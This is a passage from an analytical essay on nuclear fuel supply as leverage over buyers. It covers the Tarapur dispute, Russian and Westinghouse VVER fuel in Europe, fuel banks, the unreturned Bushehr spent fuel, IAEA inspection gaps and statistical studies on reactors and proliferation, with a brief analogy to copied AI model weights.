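The 1963 agreement allowed India to reprocess the spent fuel in its own facilities once both governments determined that safeguards there would be effective. India wanted to extract the plutonium, but the United States never agreed to that determination.

India also claimed that from 1993 it could use the plutonium for any purpose, including weapons. Wisconsin Project's *Tarapur* (1984), a legal brief for the American side, argued that the United States could block the extraction, that its rights would outlast 1993, and that India was already in breach by denying these rights. India did let the IAEA keep inspecting the plant after 1993, under a new agreement. In 2010 the two countries agreed on terms for reprocessing American-supplied fuel. India may reprocess the fuel in two new plants under IAEA inspection, and the United States can suspend its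 consent.

So the consent right held even after the supplier stopped supplying fuel, which Christopher had thought unlikely. But the cut-off failed in its main purpose. India never opened all its facilities to safeguards, never joined the Non-Proliferation Treaty, and tested nuclear weapons again in 1998. Its nuclear industry grew with little outside help, according to the Nuclear Threat Initiative (NTI). NRC commissioner Richard Kennedy had warned in 1980 that refusals could push buyers to find other suppliers or make their own fuel.

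The wider refusal to trade with India did hurt the country, which has little uranium of its own, but it was the suppliers who changed their rules. In 2006 Congress let the President waive several legal requirements for India, according to the Congressional Research Service's *U.S. Nuclear Cooperation with India*, and in 2008 the other main suppliers lifted their ban. In its new agreement with Washington, India obtained American support for a reserve of fuel to last the lifetime of its reactors, which the 1963 agreement had forbidden.

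### Russia's position in 2026

Russia now holds the strongest position in the fuel trade, but that position is weaker than headlines usually suggest. In April 2026 Rosatom was building 20 reactors in seven countries, according to Nikitin and Gorchakov. OSW's *An uncertain future for Rosatom's nuclear technology exports* reports that all these deals are old, and that by the end of 2025 Rosatom had not signed a binding contract for a new project for five years.

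Each of these reactors will need fuel for decades, but not every buyer will depend on Russia for it. China, for example, will make its own fuel for its Russian reactors under licence.

Russia is also the largest enricher of uranium. *Rosatom* (Prokopenko, 2023) put its share of world capacity at 46%. *EU enriched uranium imports from Russia rise* (S&P Global, 2026) puts that capacity at more than 27 million separative work units a year, the standard measure of enrichment. Russia's share of sales in the West is much lower. It did 22.6% of the enrichment for EU utilities in 2025, down from 37.9% in 2023. *The European Union reduces its dependency on nuclear fuel supply from Russia* (vaee) explains that the utilities were building up stocks in 2023. Russia supplied 24.5% of the enriched uranium that the United States imported in 2025.

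Dependence is deepest where a country needs Russian assemblies as well as Russian enrichment. Five EU countries have 19 VVERs between them. Excluding Bulgaria, whose figures are incomplete, they bought 573 tonnes of Russian fuel in 2023, when operators hurried to stock up while preparing to leave their Russian supplier, and 379 tonnes in 2025. From 2022 to 2025 they paid Russia about €1.9 billion for fuel, up from €1.2 billion in the four years before the invasion of Ukraine.

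### Changing to Westinghouse fuel

Ukraine began looking for a second fuel supplier in 1992, soon after inheriting its reactors. Energoatom, its state nuclear company, says the country had also inherited complete technological dependence on TVEL. In 2005 engineers loaded six test assemblies from the American company Westinghouse at the South Ukraine plant. Larger batches followed from 2010, but in 2012 inspectors found damaged assemblies, and Ukraine stopped loading the fuel until Westinghouse had redesigned it. The first reactor fuelled entirely with Westinghouse assemblies started in 2018, 26 years after Ukraine began its search.

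That work was for the VVER-1000. Ukraine's two smaller VVER-440s need a different assembly, and Westinghouse delivered the first of those in September 2023. Westinghouse could build on an earlier design because it had once helped supply the Loviisa plant in Finland. TVEL won back the Finnish contract in the 2000s, and the rival assembly disappeared from the market. TVEL also took the Temelín plant in the Czech Republic from Westinghouse in 2010. How quickly a buyer can replace its supplier therefore depends partly on whether anyone kept buying from the second supplier when the first was cheaper.

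Energoatom stopped buying Russian fuel when Russia invaded Ukraine in February 2022. That June it signed an agreement for Westinghouse to supply all its operating reactors, as Nuclear News' *Westinghouse to supply all fuel for Ukraine fleet, plus more AP1000 units* (2022) reported. Its two reactors at Khmelnytskyi still had no Westinghouse fuel and ran for about two more years on Russian assemblies bought before the invasion, according to Energoatom's *The first batches of Westinghouse nuclear fuel delivered to Khmelnytsky NPP*. That is roughly how long one or two stored reloads last in the table above.

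Even Ukraine hasn't finished replacing Russian fuel. Westinghouse (2026) reported in April that all nine reactors Ukraine still operates were using its fuel, but some still contain Russian assemblies too, and the company expects the last of these to be gone in 2028. Russia occupies Ukraine's other six reactors, at Zaporizhzhia. Ukraine has started making some fuel assembly parts itself.

| Country | VVERs | Progress with Westinghouse fuel by 2026 |
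|---|---|---|
| Ukraine | 9 in operation | In use at all nine; complete in 2028 |
| Bulgaria | 2 | Half the core of one reactor; test assemblies planned for the other |
| Finland | 2 | In use in one reactor since 2024 |
| Czech Republic | 6 | First deliveries in 2025; loading has to wait for licences |
| Slovakia | 5 | Licensing under way at two reactors |
| Hungary | 4 | Licensing started; first delivery planned for 2028 |

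Operators who followed Ukraine have moved faster. Bulgaria loaded its first Westinghouse assemblies in June 2024, about a year and a half after signing the contract. But operators replace only part of a core at each refueling, so two years after the first loading, half the assemblies in that reactor were still Russian.

The EU's nuclear supply agency announced that by the end of 2025 every VVER operator in the EU had a contract with a supplier outside Russia, according to World Nuclear News' *US, EU bodies report on nuclear fuel market situation*. This is progress, but having a contract doesn't mean an operator is already using the new fuel. Slovakia has signed with Westinghouse but has also extended its Russian contract to 2030. Hungary plans to get three-quarters of its fuel after 2028 from the French company Framatome, which doesn't yet have its own VVER fuel technology and will assemble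 the Russian design under a Russian licence. That fuel would be assembled in the EU, but Rosatom could presumably still object to the use of its design.

### Cut-offs, threats and sales that continued

The clearest cases of suppliers stopping deliveries for political reasons come from North America, despite the worry about Russian fuel. The United States did so at Tarapur, and Canada halted uranium shipments to the European Community and Japan for about a year from January 1977, until they accepted tighter controls. They gave way where India had not, probably because Canada was asking for much less. Most of them had already renounced nuclear weapons, so the new conditions meant some paperwork and some loss of pride, whereas India would have had to open the facilities on which its weapons option depended.

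Russia has so far only threatened to withhold supplies. In 2022 its government discussed banning uranium exports, and in November 2024 it announced limits on enriched uranium for the United States, in response to an American ban on Russian imports from 2028. According to OSW, those limits have not been applied in practice. American imports from Russia rose by almost a fifth in 2025, to 400 tonnes. OSW also found no case since 2022 in which the Kremlin had ordered Rosatom to halt fuel exports as blackmail, although it had used the gas company Gazprom in that way. Ukraine itself ended its fuel trade with Russia.

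Rosatom has shown this restraint partly because it needs its customers. The United States alone buys up to half of Russia's enrichment exports, for around a billion dollars a year. Other buyers would also notice if Rosatom cut a customer off. A country choosing a reactor that will run for 60 years wants a supplier that delivers during political quarrels, and OSW thinks Rosatom's record since 2022 has strengthened its reputation for doing so.

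The possible losses are still very uneven. The four EU countries with complete figures paid Russia €465 million for VVER fuel in 2025. They have 15 VVER-440s and two VVER-1000s, or about 8,600 megawatts. Assume that these run 90% of the time and that their electricity is worth €60 per megawatt-hour:

- 8,600 megawatts × 8,760 hours × 0.9 = about 68 million megawatt-hours a year
- 68 million × €60 = about €4.1 billion a year

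The electricity is worth almost nine times as much as the fuel, so a cut-off would hurt the buyers far more than Rosatom if they had no stocks or other suppliers. But if the buyers had a year or two of fuel in store, Rosatom would lose its income at once, while they would lose nothing until their stocks ran out. By then, some of them would have Westinghouse fuel.

Dependence can influence a buyer even if the supplier never cuts off fuel or threatens to. The EU has adopted 20 packages of sanctions against Russia in more than four years of war, but none restricts nuclear fuel. OSW attributes this largely to Rosatom's importance as a supplier. Nikitin and Gorchakov think technical dependence is becoming less important, since Western companies will soon be able to replace the Russian supplies, and that political inertia and cost now matter more. Both explanations fit the differences between countries.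 Finland and the Czech Republic have cut their purchases to pre-war levels or below, while Hungary and Slovakia, which have the same type of reactor, have been much slower to do so.

### Fuel banks

A buyer with one or two reactors can't easily persuade a company to develop a second fuel for them. Governments have therefore set up international reserves of enriched uranium for countries whose supplier fails to deliver. The best known is the IAEA's fuel bank, which opened in 2019 at a metallurgical plant in Ust-Kamenogorsk, Kazakhstan. It holds 90 tonnes of low-enriched uranium, enough to run one large light-water reactor for about three years. Donors, including the American investor Warren Buffett, gave 150 million dollars to create it.

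A country can buy from the bank at the market price if it has lost its supply for reasons that are neither technical nor commercial and can't get fuel any other way. It must have safeguards on all its nuclear material, and the IAEA must have no unresolved concerns about its compliance. The bank is meant to protect buyers from political pressure and so remove one of the reasons for building an enrichment plant.

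No country is known to have bought from the bank, or from a similar reserve that Russia has kept at Angarsk in Siberia since 2010. Supporters can fairly answer that insurance is useful even when nobody makes a claim, and that a supplier has less reason to cut off a customer who can buy elsewhere. But there is little sign that the bank affects governments' plans. The United Arab Emirates gave up enrichment in 2009, ten years before the bank opened, and Saudi Arabia still wants to enrich uranium.

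The bank also would not have helped much in the cases where buyers worried most. India could make its own assemblies and needed only the kind of uranium the bank stores, but it would have been ineligible because it would not accept safeguards on every facility. VVER operators in the EU would meet the conditions, but in 2022 they lacked a second manufacturer of assemblies. The bank could not have supplied assemblies, because it stores its uranium as a compound in steel cylinders. The operators instead signed contracts with Westinghouse and built up their own stocks. In 2025, EU utilities were still buying more nuclear material than they loaded into their reactors.

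## Taking back spent fuel

India had leverage over its American supplier because the plutonium in Tarapur's spent fuel stayed in India. A supplier can avoid this problem by taking back the spent fuel. This is safer than relying on the buyer's promise not to misuse the plutonium, because the buyer no longer has it. An AI supplier can't do the same, because it can't recall weights that have been copied.

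Buyers sometimes want take-back as well, because a country with one or two reactors rarely wants to build a permanent store for highly radioactive waste. Turkey made take-back a condition of the Akkuyu tender that it cancelled in 2009, according to World Nuclear News' *Russian plant for Turkey's Akkuyu*. But the fuel may not move even when both sides have agreed to take-back. Iran promised in 2005 to return the spent fuel from its Bushehr reactor to Russia, and in 2026 about 210 tonnes of it were still at the plant.

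### What has to happen before the fuel leaves

Spent fuel has to cool at the plant before it can be shipped. According to Arms Control Today's *Iran, Russia Reach Nuclear Agreement*, a Russian government expert assumed in 2005 that fuel from Bushehr would need to cool for two years, while other Russian officials had told the Americans three to five. So even a buyer that returns all its spent fuel on time always has several years' worth of plutonium on its territory.

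The supplier's country also has to let the fuel in. In 1991 Russia banned imports of radioactive material for storage or burial, though not for reprocessing. A set of laws in 2001 also allowed imports for temporary storage. Each import still needs a treaty with the other country and an environmental study of the transfer (Bilezikçi Pekar, *Turkey’s Nuclear Power Plans and Nuclear Fuel Cycle Options*, 2014).

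The two sides then have to agree on a price, and they may disagree about who should pay whom. A buyer that has paid for the fuel can regard the uranium and plutonium left in it as valuable property, while the supplier can regard the spent fuel as waste and charge for accepting it. According to Chuen's *Russian Spent Nuclear Fuel*, Russia's nuclear ministry, Minatom (later Rosatom), hoped to use profits from importing spent fuel to pay for environmental clean-up at home.

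Finally, the supplier needs somewhere to put the fuel. Russia stores VVER fuel in a large pool at Zheleznogorsk in Siberia, where it was still building a reprocessing plant in 2014. Reprocessing produces highly radioactive waste, which the supplier may want to send back to the buyer.

A buyer depends less on take-back than on fuel supply. If the supplier stops collecting the spent fuel, the reactor can run until its storage pool is full, and the operator can build more storage in the meantime.

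### The Soviet practice and how it ended

The Soviet Union required foreign buyers of its power reactors to return their spent fuel. Bilezikçi Pekar lists Bulgaria, Finland, the Czech Republic and Slovakia among the countries with such contracts, along with Ukraine, Armenia and Kazakhstan, which were then Soviet republics. Returning the fuel limited the plutonium at a foreign plant to what was in the core and in the fuel still cooling.

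The practice of taking back spent fuel ended for reasons that had little to do with weapons. Russia's import rules of the 1990s exempted the old Soviet contracts, but most of these expired in the middle of the decade. For new customers, a decree of July 1995 required Minatom to return the waste from reprocessing within thirty days to the country that had sent the fuel. A customer would have had to pay to send its fuel to Russia and then take back the most troublesome part of it. The International Panel on Fissile Materials, a group of independent experts, thought this was the most likely reason so few foreign customers were interested.

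Russia later removed this obstacle for its own fuel. The 2001 laws let the government decide whether the waste had to go back, and under rules issued in 2003, waste from Russian-made fuel could generally stay in Russia. In 2006, after public protests, Sergei Kiriyenko, then head of Rosatom, ruled out importing spent fuel of foreign origin but said that Russia would keep taking back its own. By the time Bushehr started up in 2011, Russian law and Rosatom's stated policy both allowed its spent fuel to return to Russia.

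### A duty at Bushehr, an option at Akkuyu

The Akkuyu agreement is much vaguer about spent fuel than Turkey's tender was. In January 2010, the *Joint Statement* by the Russian deputy prime minister and the Turkish energy minister (Sechin and Yildiz, 2010) still listed "removal of spent nuclear fuel of Russian origin" among the areas for cooperation. The agreement that followed in May provides only that such fuel "may be reprocessed in the Russian Federation", and even this is "subject to separate agreement that may be agreed by the Parties".

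This clause doesn't oblige Turkey to send the fuel or Russia to accept it. Rosatom's project company has to manage the waste, but it could presumably meet that duty by storing the fuel in Turkey. According to the plant's environmental assessment, the four reactors would produce about 90 tonnes of spent fuel a year, or 5,382 tonnes over 60 years. If 1% of that is plutonium, the total would be about 54 tonnes of plutonium.

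Iran committed to return the spent fuel from Bushehr's first reactor as soon as it is safe to transport, according to NTI's *Bushehr Nuclear Power Plant (BNPP)*. Rosatom committed to take back all the spent fuel from the reactors that Russia agreed in 2014 to build in Iran, according to *Nuclear Power in Iran*, a survey by the World Nuclear Association, an industry body.

| | What the two sides agreed | What has happened |
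|---|---|---|
| Akkuyu, 2010 | Fuel may go to Russia if they make a separate agreement | No spent fuel yet |
| Bushehr 1, 2005 | Iran must return the fuel once it is safe to transport | About 210 tonnes at the plant in 2026 |
| New Russian reactors in Iran, 2014 | Rosatom will take all used fuel back | No reactor finished yet |

A firm duty to return spent fuel saves the supplier from negotiating again after the reactor has started. But "safe to transport" doesn't set a date, and Russian officials disagreed by up to three years about when the fuel would meet that condition. Either side could delay the return, at least for a while, without clearly breaking the agreement.

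### How Russia got Iran's promise

German engineers began building two reactors at Bushehr, on the Persian Gulf, in 1975. Work stopped in 1979, the year of the Islamic revolution, and Iraqi air raids later damaged the site. Russia signed a contract in January 1995 to finish the first unit, which meant fitting a VVER-1000 into buildings designed for a German reactor.

Sources disagree about when Iran promised to return the fuel. *Iran's Centrifuges and Bushehr* (Hibbs 2014) places the promise in a contract that followed Russia and Iran's 1992 agreement to complete the Bushehr reactor. But Digges (2002) reported for the environmental group Bellona that Minatom documents leaked to Greenpeace in July 2002 showed the ministry still had no binding agreement on return. The documents are better evidence of what had been agreed by 2002, and Rosatom itself later dated the return agreement to 2005.

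American pressure helped bring it about. The United States had wanted Russia to abandon Bushehr, but in July 2002 American officials said they wouldn't object publicly if Russia took steps to reduce the risk, such as requiring the fuel's return. Minatom refused to deliver any fuel until Iran signed, according to Bellona.

Iran wanted to be paid for the spent fuel it gave back, and this held up the deal for two years. On 27 February 2005 the head of Russia's atomic energy agency, Alexander Rumyantsev, announced that the two sides had signed. Russia would supply fuel for ten years, and Iran would return it after use. At the time, Russia expected the reactor to start in late 2006, and the government expert thought the first spent fuel would go to Zheleznogorsk in 2011 at the earliest.

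Russia's leverage was greatest at this point, because Iran had a nearly finished reactor and no fuel for it. The promise also satisfied the critics who mattered most to Moscow, since the US government did not publicly criticise the deal. Ten years later, when the reactor had been running for almost four years, TASS's *Returning spent nuclear fuel to Russia from Iran envisaged in agreements* quoted a Rosatom spokesman, who recalled that experts had feared Iran would learn to extract plutonium from the spent fuel. The spokesman said that "after a protocol was signed, all worries were gone."

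### From Russian to Iranian operators

Russia delivered the first 82 tonnes of fuel in December 2007 and January 2008, and the IAEA sealed it. In February 2011, shortly before the planned start, engineers found that a pump from the 1970s had failed and might have shed metal particles into the cooling water. They had to unload the fuel, clean it and put it back. The reactor started on 8 May 2011 and began supplying the grid that September.

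The particles caused more trouble in October 2012, when the operators moved the fuel into the spent fuel pool after only two months of use. They reloaded the reactor and restarted it in December. The IAEA apparently didn't get a full explanation at the time. Other governments were concerned, with some reason, because fuel that leaves a reactor early contains plutonium closer to weapons grade.

Russia had also expected to keep a share in running the plant. Under the preliminary plan, a company owned half by Russia and half by Iran would operate it during a one-year warranty period, and in 2010 the two sides extended this to as much as three years. But in September 2011 Rosatom announced that under Iranian law only a national company could operate the plant, so the Russians would have to work as contractors.

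This changed little in the control room at first. In May 2012 a senior manager at Russia's nuclear power company said there was "not a single Iranian operator at Bushehr", although some had trained in Russia. Iran took over the plant in September 2013, and Russian experts stayed to advise and assist during the two-year guarantee period. In January 2014 one Russian contractor still had 270 employees insured to work there.

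Akkuyu will have no such handover. At Bushehr, Russia's main power after 2013 was its control over the supply of new fuel. Hibbs explained that Iran couldn't make VVER assemblies because it had no licence for the design. But Russia had promised in the 1992 agreement to supply fuel "for the entire lifespan of the nuclear power plant", and Rosatom hoped fuel sales would make up for the hundreds of millions of dollars Russia had lost on construction. Both were good reasons not to stop deliveries over unreturned spent fuel.

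### The 210 tonnes

Bushehr shut down for its first fuel change in early 2014. If spent fuel must cool for five years before it can travel, the first batch was ready in 2019, and everything removed before the spring of 2021 was ready by April 2026. Yet in 2026 Rosatom's head, Alexey Likhachev, said the plant held about 210 tonnes of spent fuel, with about 70 more tonnes of fuel in the core. Gorchakov (2026), in *Another Russia-Linked Nuclear Power Plant Is at Risk From War*, estimated that this is roughly what a VVER-1000 would have produced since 2011, so the fuel must have accumulated in Iran.

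The reactor's energy output supports that conclusion. By the spring of 2026 it had produced about 7.85 million megawatt-days of heat, or roughly 37,000 for each of the 210 tonnes of spent fuel. A physicist whom Bilezikçi Pekar consulted put the typical figure for Russia's newer VVER-1200 at 60,000 to 70,000. Bushehr's older design and low-enriched first core would explain a lower figure. But if Iran had already sent a large amount of spent fuel to Russia, the plant would have used much more than 210 tonnes, and the output per tonne would be lower still.

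Henry Sokolski, who heads the Nonproliferation Policy Education Center in Washington, says Russia never took the fuel back. The tonnage doesn't rule out one small shipment, but it shows that the regular returns promised in 2005 had not taken place. The 2015 nuclear deal between Iran and six world powers didn't change this, although Iran declared there that it intended to ship out all its spent fuel.

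Neither government has given a convincing public reason. Cost is a plausible one, since Sokolski proposes that Saudi Arabia or another Gulf state pay for the shipments. Russia also had little to gain from insisting on returns. The promise had already served its diplomatic purpose before the reactor started, and taking the fuel back would have cost money and filled space in the Siberian pool.

### How much plutonium is there?

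In April 2026 Sokolski estimated the plutonium from the reactor's total heat output, in an article for the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists*:

- 7,851,750 megawatt-days × 0.25 grams of plutonium each = about 2,000 kilograms
- with a correction for the first load of fuel, which made about 0.4 grams per megawatt-day = about 2,100 kilograms
- 2,100 kilograms ÷ 10 kilograms per bomb = more than 200 bombs

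The total is plausible, since 1% of 210 tonnes is also 2,100 kilograms. It is slightly too high for the pool alone, because the fuel still in the core produced part of the heat and contains part of the plutonium. It also agrees with a 2003 estimate by John Bolton, then a senior State Department official, who told Congress that Iran could build over 80 weapons after running the reactor for five or six years. Both estimates come to roughly 14 bombs' worth of plutonium a year.

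The same figures show how much take-back could have achieved. From September 2011 to April 2026, Bushehr made on average about 145 kilograms of plutonium a year. If Iran had returned all its fuel as soon as it was cool enough, the pool would still have contained the following:

| Cooling time | Plutonium in the pool | Bombs, at 10 kg each |
|---|---|---|
| 2 years | about 290 kg | 29 |
| 3 years | about 435 kg | 43 |
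| 5 years | about 725 kg | 72 |

Prompt returns would have removed more than half of the plutonium, and the rest would have been in the most radioactive fuel, which is the hardest to handle. But even perfect take-back would have left enough plutonium for dozens of bombs, and one would be enough to cause a crisis. Take-back is therefore better at limiting the size of an arsenal than at preventing a first weapon.

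### Could Iran use it?

Several experts think Sokolski exaggerates the danger. Gorchakov called weapons use "highly unlikely", because the plutonium is poorly suited to bombs, Iran would need complex reprocessing facilities, and the IAEA accounts for the fuel. The Iranian scholar Sasan Karimi also argued people had overstated the risk, according to ExchangeMonitor's *Iran nuclear plant debate revives calls for tighter spent fuel safeguards* (2026).

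David Albright, a physicist and former weapons inspector, gave more specific reasons in an interview carried by radio station WHMI. The Iranian weapons documents known as the Nuclear Archive contain no design for a plutonium bomb. He also expected inspectors to detect a diversion, after which Russia would undoubtedly stop supplying fuel and a multibillion-dollar reactor would have to shut down. Andrea Stricker of the Foundation for Defense of Democracies, a hawkish Washington think tank, added that Iran hasn't concentrated on plutonium since the early 2000s and would have to acquire a reprocessing plant illicitly.

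The argument about plutonium quality is the weakest of these, because even poor-quality plutonium can make a bomb. Albright accepts this but considers it "tricky" to get a large explosion. Iran's lack of a reprocessing plant is a better reason not to worry, provided that outsiders would find a hidden one in time. Sokolski is much less confident of that than the critics are, and Iran has hidden enrichment plants before.

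If Albright is right about Russia, Iran can't divert its spent fuel without losing the fresh fuel it needs to run its reactor. That should deter a government that wants electricity, but it would be a much weaker deterrent to one that had decided it needed a bomb almost regardless of the consequences.

The disagreement is more about how urgent the problem is than about what to do. Stricker also suggests that Russia could remove the accumulated fuel, and wants monthly IAEA inspections of the plant and a permanent ban on reprocessing in Iran.

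### Gaps in inspection

Before the wars of 2025 and 2026, inspectors were still checking their cameras at Bushehr only about every 90 days, the interval Sokolski criticised in 2004. After the 2015 deal, the agency asked Iran for cameras that would transmit pictures within minutes, but Iran refused. Sokolski points out that Iran has accepted similar monitoring at its Natanz enrichment plant.

After Israel and the United States bombed other Iranian nuclear sites in June 2025, Iran restricted the agency's access. Stricker credits Russia with insisting on the inspectors' return to Bushehr that August. According to Sokolski, they came on the 27th and had not been back by late April 2026. That would be a gap of almost eight months, more than twice the interval he already thought too long, and it included several weeks of war.

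Inspections had resumed by the autumn. Iran's foreign ministry said inspectors visited Bushehr at the beginning of November, according to NEWSru.co.il's *Инспекторы МАГАТЭ посетили АЭС в Бушере* (2026). Bushehr was the only site in Iran the agency had inspected in the previous quarter, according to EconoTimes' *U.S. and European Powers Press Iran to Restore IAEA Site Access* (2026). Inspectors still could not enter any of the sites bombed in June 2025, according to Al-Monitor's *IAEA increasingly concerned about Iranian enrichment plant, its report says* (2026). Iran told the agency it would not discuss monitoring while under military threat, according to Newsday's *Iran tells UN nuclear agency that monitoring cannot proceed* (2026).

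Iranian foreign ministry spokesman Esmail Baghaei said the inspections at Bushehr took place under both Iran's safeguards obligations and its contract with Russia (Теляшев, 2026, *В МИД Ирана заявили, что инспекции МАГАТЭ на АЭС "Бушер" проводятся регулярно*). This is some evidence that having a foreign supplier kept the plant open to inspectors when Iran closed other sites to them. Gorchakov gives a simpler explanation, that Iran has nothing to hide at Bushehr and so loses little by allowing inspections there. Both explanations could be true. Russia's influence seems to have been enough to get inspectors into the plant, although it has not led to the removal of the spent fuel.

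### Bushehr during the 2026 war

The United States and Israel attacked Iran again on 28 February 2026, and Rosatom began evacuating its people the same day. It first flew out 94, mostly employees' children and non-essential staff. On 3 March, 639 Russians remained. Another 150 had left by 12 March, and 163 more left on 25 March. At its lowest, Rosatom's staff at the plant numbered 20, who provided technical direction and looked after the equipment, according to *Лихачев* (Балакирев, 2026).

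In mid-March a projectile destroyed a structure 350 metres from the Bushehr reactor, according to World Nuclear News' *'Projectile' hit 350 metres from Bushehr nuclear reactor*. UN News (2026) reported that a fragment from another projectile killed a guard on 4 April, but that radiation levels did not rise. The IAEA found from satellite images that one strike had landed 75 metres from the perimeter and that the plant was undamaged. Gorchakov considered Bushehr the most dangerous site in Iran to hit, because of its running reactor and the large amount of nuclear material stored there, which take-back would have reduced.

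The evacuation did not stop the reactor. Likhachev said in the spring that unit 1 was still operating and that Iran had no plans to shut it down. The IAEA described Bushehr on 6 April as "an operating plant", according to Rudaw's *Continued military activity near Iran’s Bushehr nuclear plant risks severe accident*. The unit went offline in the autumn for planned maintenance, which was about to begin at the end of September, according to Российская газета's *Лихачев* (2026). So Iranian operators kept the reactor running with about 20 Russians at the site, 14 years after Russians had done all the work in the control room. Russia could no longer stop the plant quickly by withdrawing its staff.

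Most of the Russians who came back were there to build units 2 and 3. Eighty were working on them by late September, and six more had come for maintenance on unit 1. Rosatom had 135 people at the site by late October and planned to increase the number to 300, according to RT's *Лихачёв заявил, что проект АЭС «Бушер» выдержал испытание военными ударами* (2026).

On 28 November Iran's atomic energy organisation said that Bushehr's unit 1 was supplying electricity again after maintenance and refuelling, according to Вести.ru's *АЭС "Бушер" в Иране подключили к электросети после планового ремонта энергоблока* (2026). If the operators replaced the usual third of the core, they added about 23 tonnes of spent fuel to the pool.

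## What supplier control did to prevent weapons programmes

Bushehr started up fifteen years ago, and there is still no public evidence that Iran has tried to extract plutonium from its spent fuel. Russia's ability to stop supplying fresh fuel may be part of the reason. But inspectors might have noticed an attempt anyway, and Iran was putting its effort into enriching uranium. The same doubt applies to every claim that a supplier's control prevented a bomb.

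A supplier can deny the buyer material, for example by refusing to sell a reprocessing plant. This works even on a government that is determined to get a bomb, at least until it finds another source. A supplier can also threaten to withhold something, such as the next loan or fuel delivery, but this works only if the government values what it would lose more than the weapon. Control can also expose a diversion, which helps prevent a weapon only if somebody acts on the discovery.

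### Why a count of cases misleads

Counting how many countries that bought reactors under strict terms later sought a bomb would not by itself show whether the terms worked, because suppliers don't choose their customers at random. *Taking a Walk on the Supply Side* (Fuhrmann 2009) analysed more than 2,000 civilian nuclear agreements from 1950 to 2000 and found that suppliers mainly used them to strengthen allies, to win over the enemies of their enemies and, if they were democracies, to support other democracies. Concern about the spread of weapons explained very little. An ally with a dangerous neighbour is a likely customer and also has reasons to want a bomb, so nuclear aid and weapons programmes could occur together even if the aid didn't cause the programmes.

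Buyers also choose their suppliers and terms, so countries that already want a bomb may refuse strict terms. Suppose 40 countries accept strict terms and one later seeks a bomb, while ten refuse and four of those seek one. If the four refused because they already wanted a bomb, the terms may not have changed any country's decision, despite the large gap between the two rates (2.5% and 40%). India's refusal of full safeguards fits this pattern.

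Successful threats are even harder to count, as Nicholas Miller, a political scientist at Dartmouth College, argued in *The Secret Success of Nonproliferation Sanctions* (2014). Congress passed laws in the later 1970s that made American sanctions against weapons programmes much more likely. Using worldwide data from 1950 to 2000, Miller found that countries that depended heavily on the United States were less likely to start such programmes after this change. Those that went ahead had less to lose, so the sanctions that Washington imposed usually failed. Counting only those cases would make sanctions look ineffective.

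Miller's argument is convincing, but it provides little evidence about reactors in particular, because his measure of dependence covers both trade and security. A government that feared losing American fuel usually also feared losing American military protection, and that protection gave it less reason to want a bomb.

### What the statistical studies found

In a second article, *Spreading Temptation* (2009), Fuhrmann used civilian nuclear agreements to test whether peaceful help leads to weapons. He concluded that even help that seems harmless, such as training scientists or providing a power reactor, made countries more likely to seek nuclear weapons and eventually to acquire them.

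Matthew Kroenig's *Importing the Bomb* (2009) covered a much narrower class of exports, which he called sensitive assistance: enrichment technology, reprocessing technology and bomb designs. He found that countries that received it were more likely to acquire nuclear weapons than similar countries that didn't.

These findings point to different policies. Kroenig's result supports the usual practice of selling reactors but not the sensitive plants. Fuhrmann's result implies that the reactors are a problem too. Bluth, Kroenig and colleagues (2010) soon disagreed with Fuhrmann directly in *Civilian Nuclear Cooperation and the Proliferation of Nuclear Weapons*, a reply published in the same journal as his article.

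In *Why Nuclear Energy Programs Rarely Lead to Proliferation*, Miller (2017) asked whether countries with power reactors start weapons programmes more often than others. For each year from 1954 to 2000, he recorded whether each country had a reactor and whether it started a weapons programme the following year. The one-year gap makes it less likely that a reactor built because of a weapons programme is counted as a cause of that programme.

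| Country's situation in a given year | Annual chance of starting a weapons programme | Country-years |
|---|---|---|
| Power reactor operating | 0.17% | 592 |
| No power reactor operating | 0.25% | 5,606 |
| Reactor operating or under construction | 0.51% | 780 |
| Neither | 0.20% | 5,418 |

The last two rows look bad for reactor exports, because the risk more than doubles. But the percentages conceal how few cases there are:

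- 0.51% of 780 = about 4 weapons programmes
- 0.20% of 5,418 = about 11 weapons programmes

With so few cases, the result depends heavily on one country, Iran. It counts as having a reactor under construction, although work at Bushehr had stopped by the time its weapons programme began. In Miller's simplest model, the probability of seeing so strong an association by chance alone was 9% with Iran included and 26% without it.

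Wealth and industry also complicate the comparison, since an industrial country can more easily build both reactors and bombs. When Miller allowed for this, having a reactor in operation or under construction raised the odds of starting a weapons programme by a factor of 1.4. Applied to the 0.20% in the table, that would give about 0.28% a year. Industrial capacity raised the odds by a factor of 7.24. He ran nine models in all, using different measures of nuclear energy and different controls. The association between nuclear energy and starting a weapons programme was negative in seven of them, and he could not distinguish it from zero in any of the nine.

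Miller accepts that a study with so few cases could easily miss a real effect, but answers that most of his estimates were small and negative, while the usual view predicts a large positive effect. Nuclear energy also did not clearly help countries that were already seeking a bomb. Four of the nine with energy programmes succeeded, compared with three of the eight without. North Korea is hard to classify because a foreign consortium briefly had power reactors under construction there. Counting it as a country with an energy programme changes the figures to five of ten and two of seven.

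Fuhrmann and Miller could both be right, because they counted different things. More than twenty countries in Fuhrmann's data signed agreements on nuclear power but never began building a power reactor. Such a country may gain trained specialists without a large, visible plant or a need for foreign fuel. This combination might be the riskiest, though neither study tested it.

Miller's later work narrows the disagreement but doesn't settle it. These studies also compare countries that received nuclear exports with countries that didn't, rather than comparing strict terms of supply with lax ones, so they can't show whether fuel contracts, spent-fuel take-back or foreign operators made any difference. Individual cases are better evidence for that.

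### Programmes outside the reactor trade

Miller thinks energy programmes discourage weapons partly because they attract attention. A country that buys reactors deals with foreign firms, which intelligence agencies can watch, and usually has to accept inspections.

The best support for this comes from countries that stayed out of the trade. After Israel bombed Iraq's Osirak research reactor in 1981, Iraq acquired enrichment technology largely unnoticed. In 1983 the CIA could not identify a weapons programme there, and judged that Iraq's chances of having a nuclear capability by the 1990s depended critically on a foreign supplier selling it a reactor, preferably a power reactor. North Korea began building its own reactor in about 1980. American intelligence agencies detected it two years later, but officials weren't convinced that the country was seeking weapons until 1989.

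The CIA's mistake points to a weakness in supplier control. Its analysts expected a weapons programme to rely on the reactor trade, where suppliers could see it, but Iraq used a different route. Conditions on reactor exports can therefore make reactors harder to use for weapons without stopping a determined government from switching to a route that no supplier controls.

### South Korea, 1975–76

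In 1971 the United States withdrew one of the two army divisions protecting South Korea, about 20,000 soldiers, and President Park Chung-hee soon approved secret work towards a bomb. To obtain plutonium for it, South Korea arranged in 1975 to buy a small reprocessing plant from France and justified the purchase as part of its energy programme.

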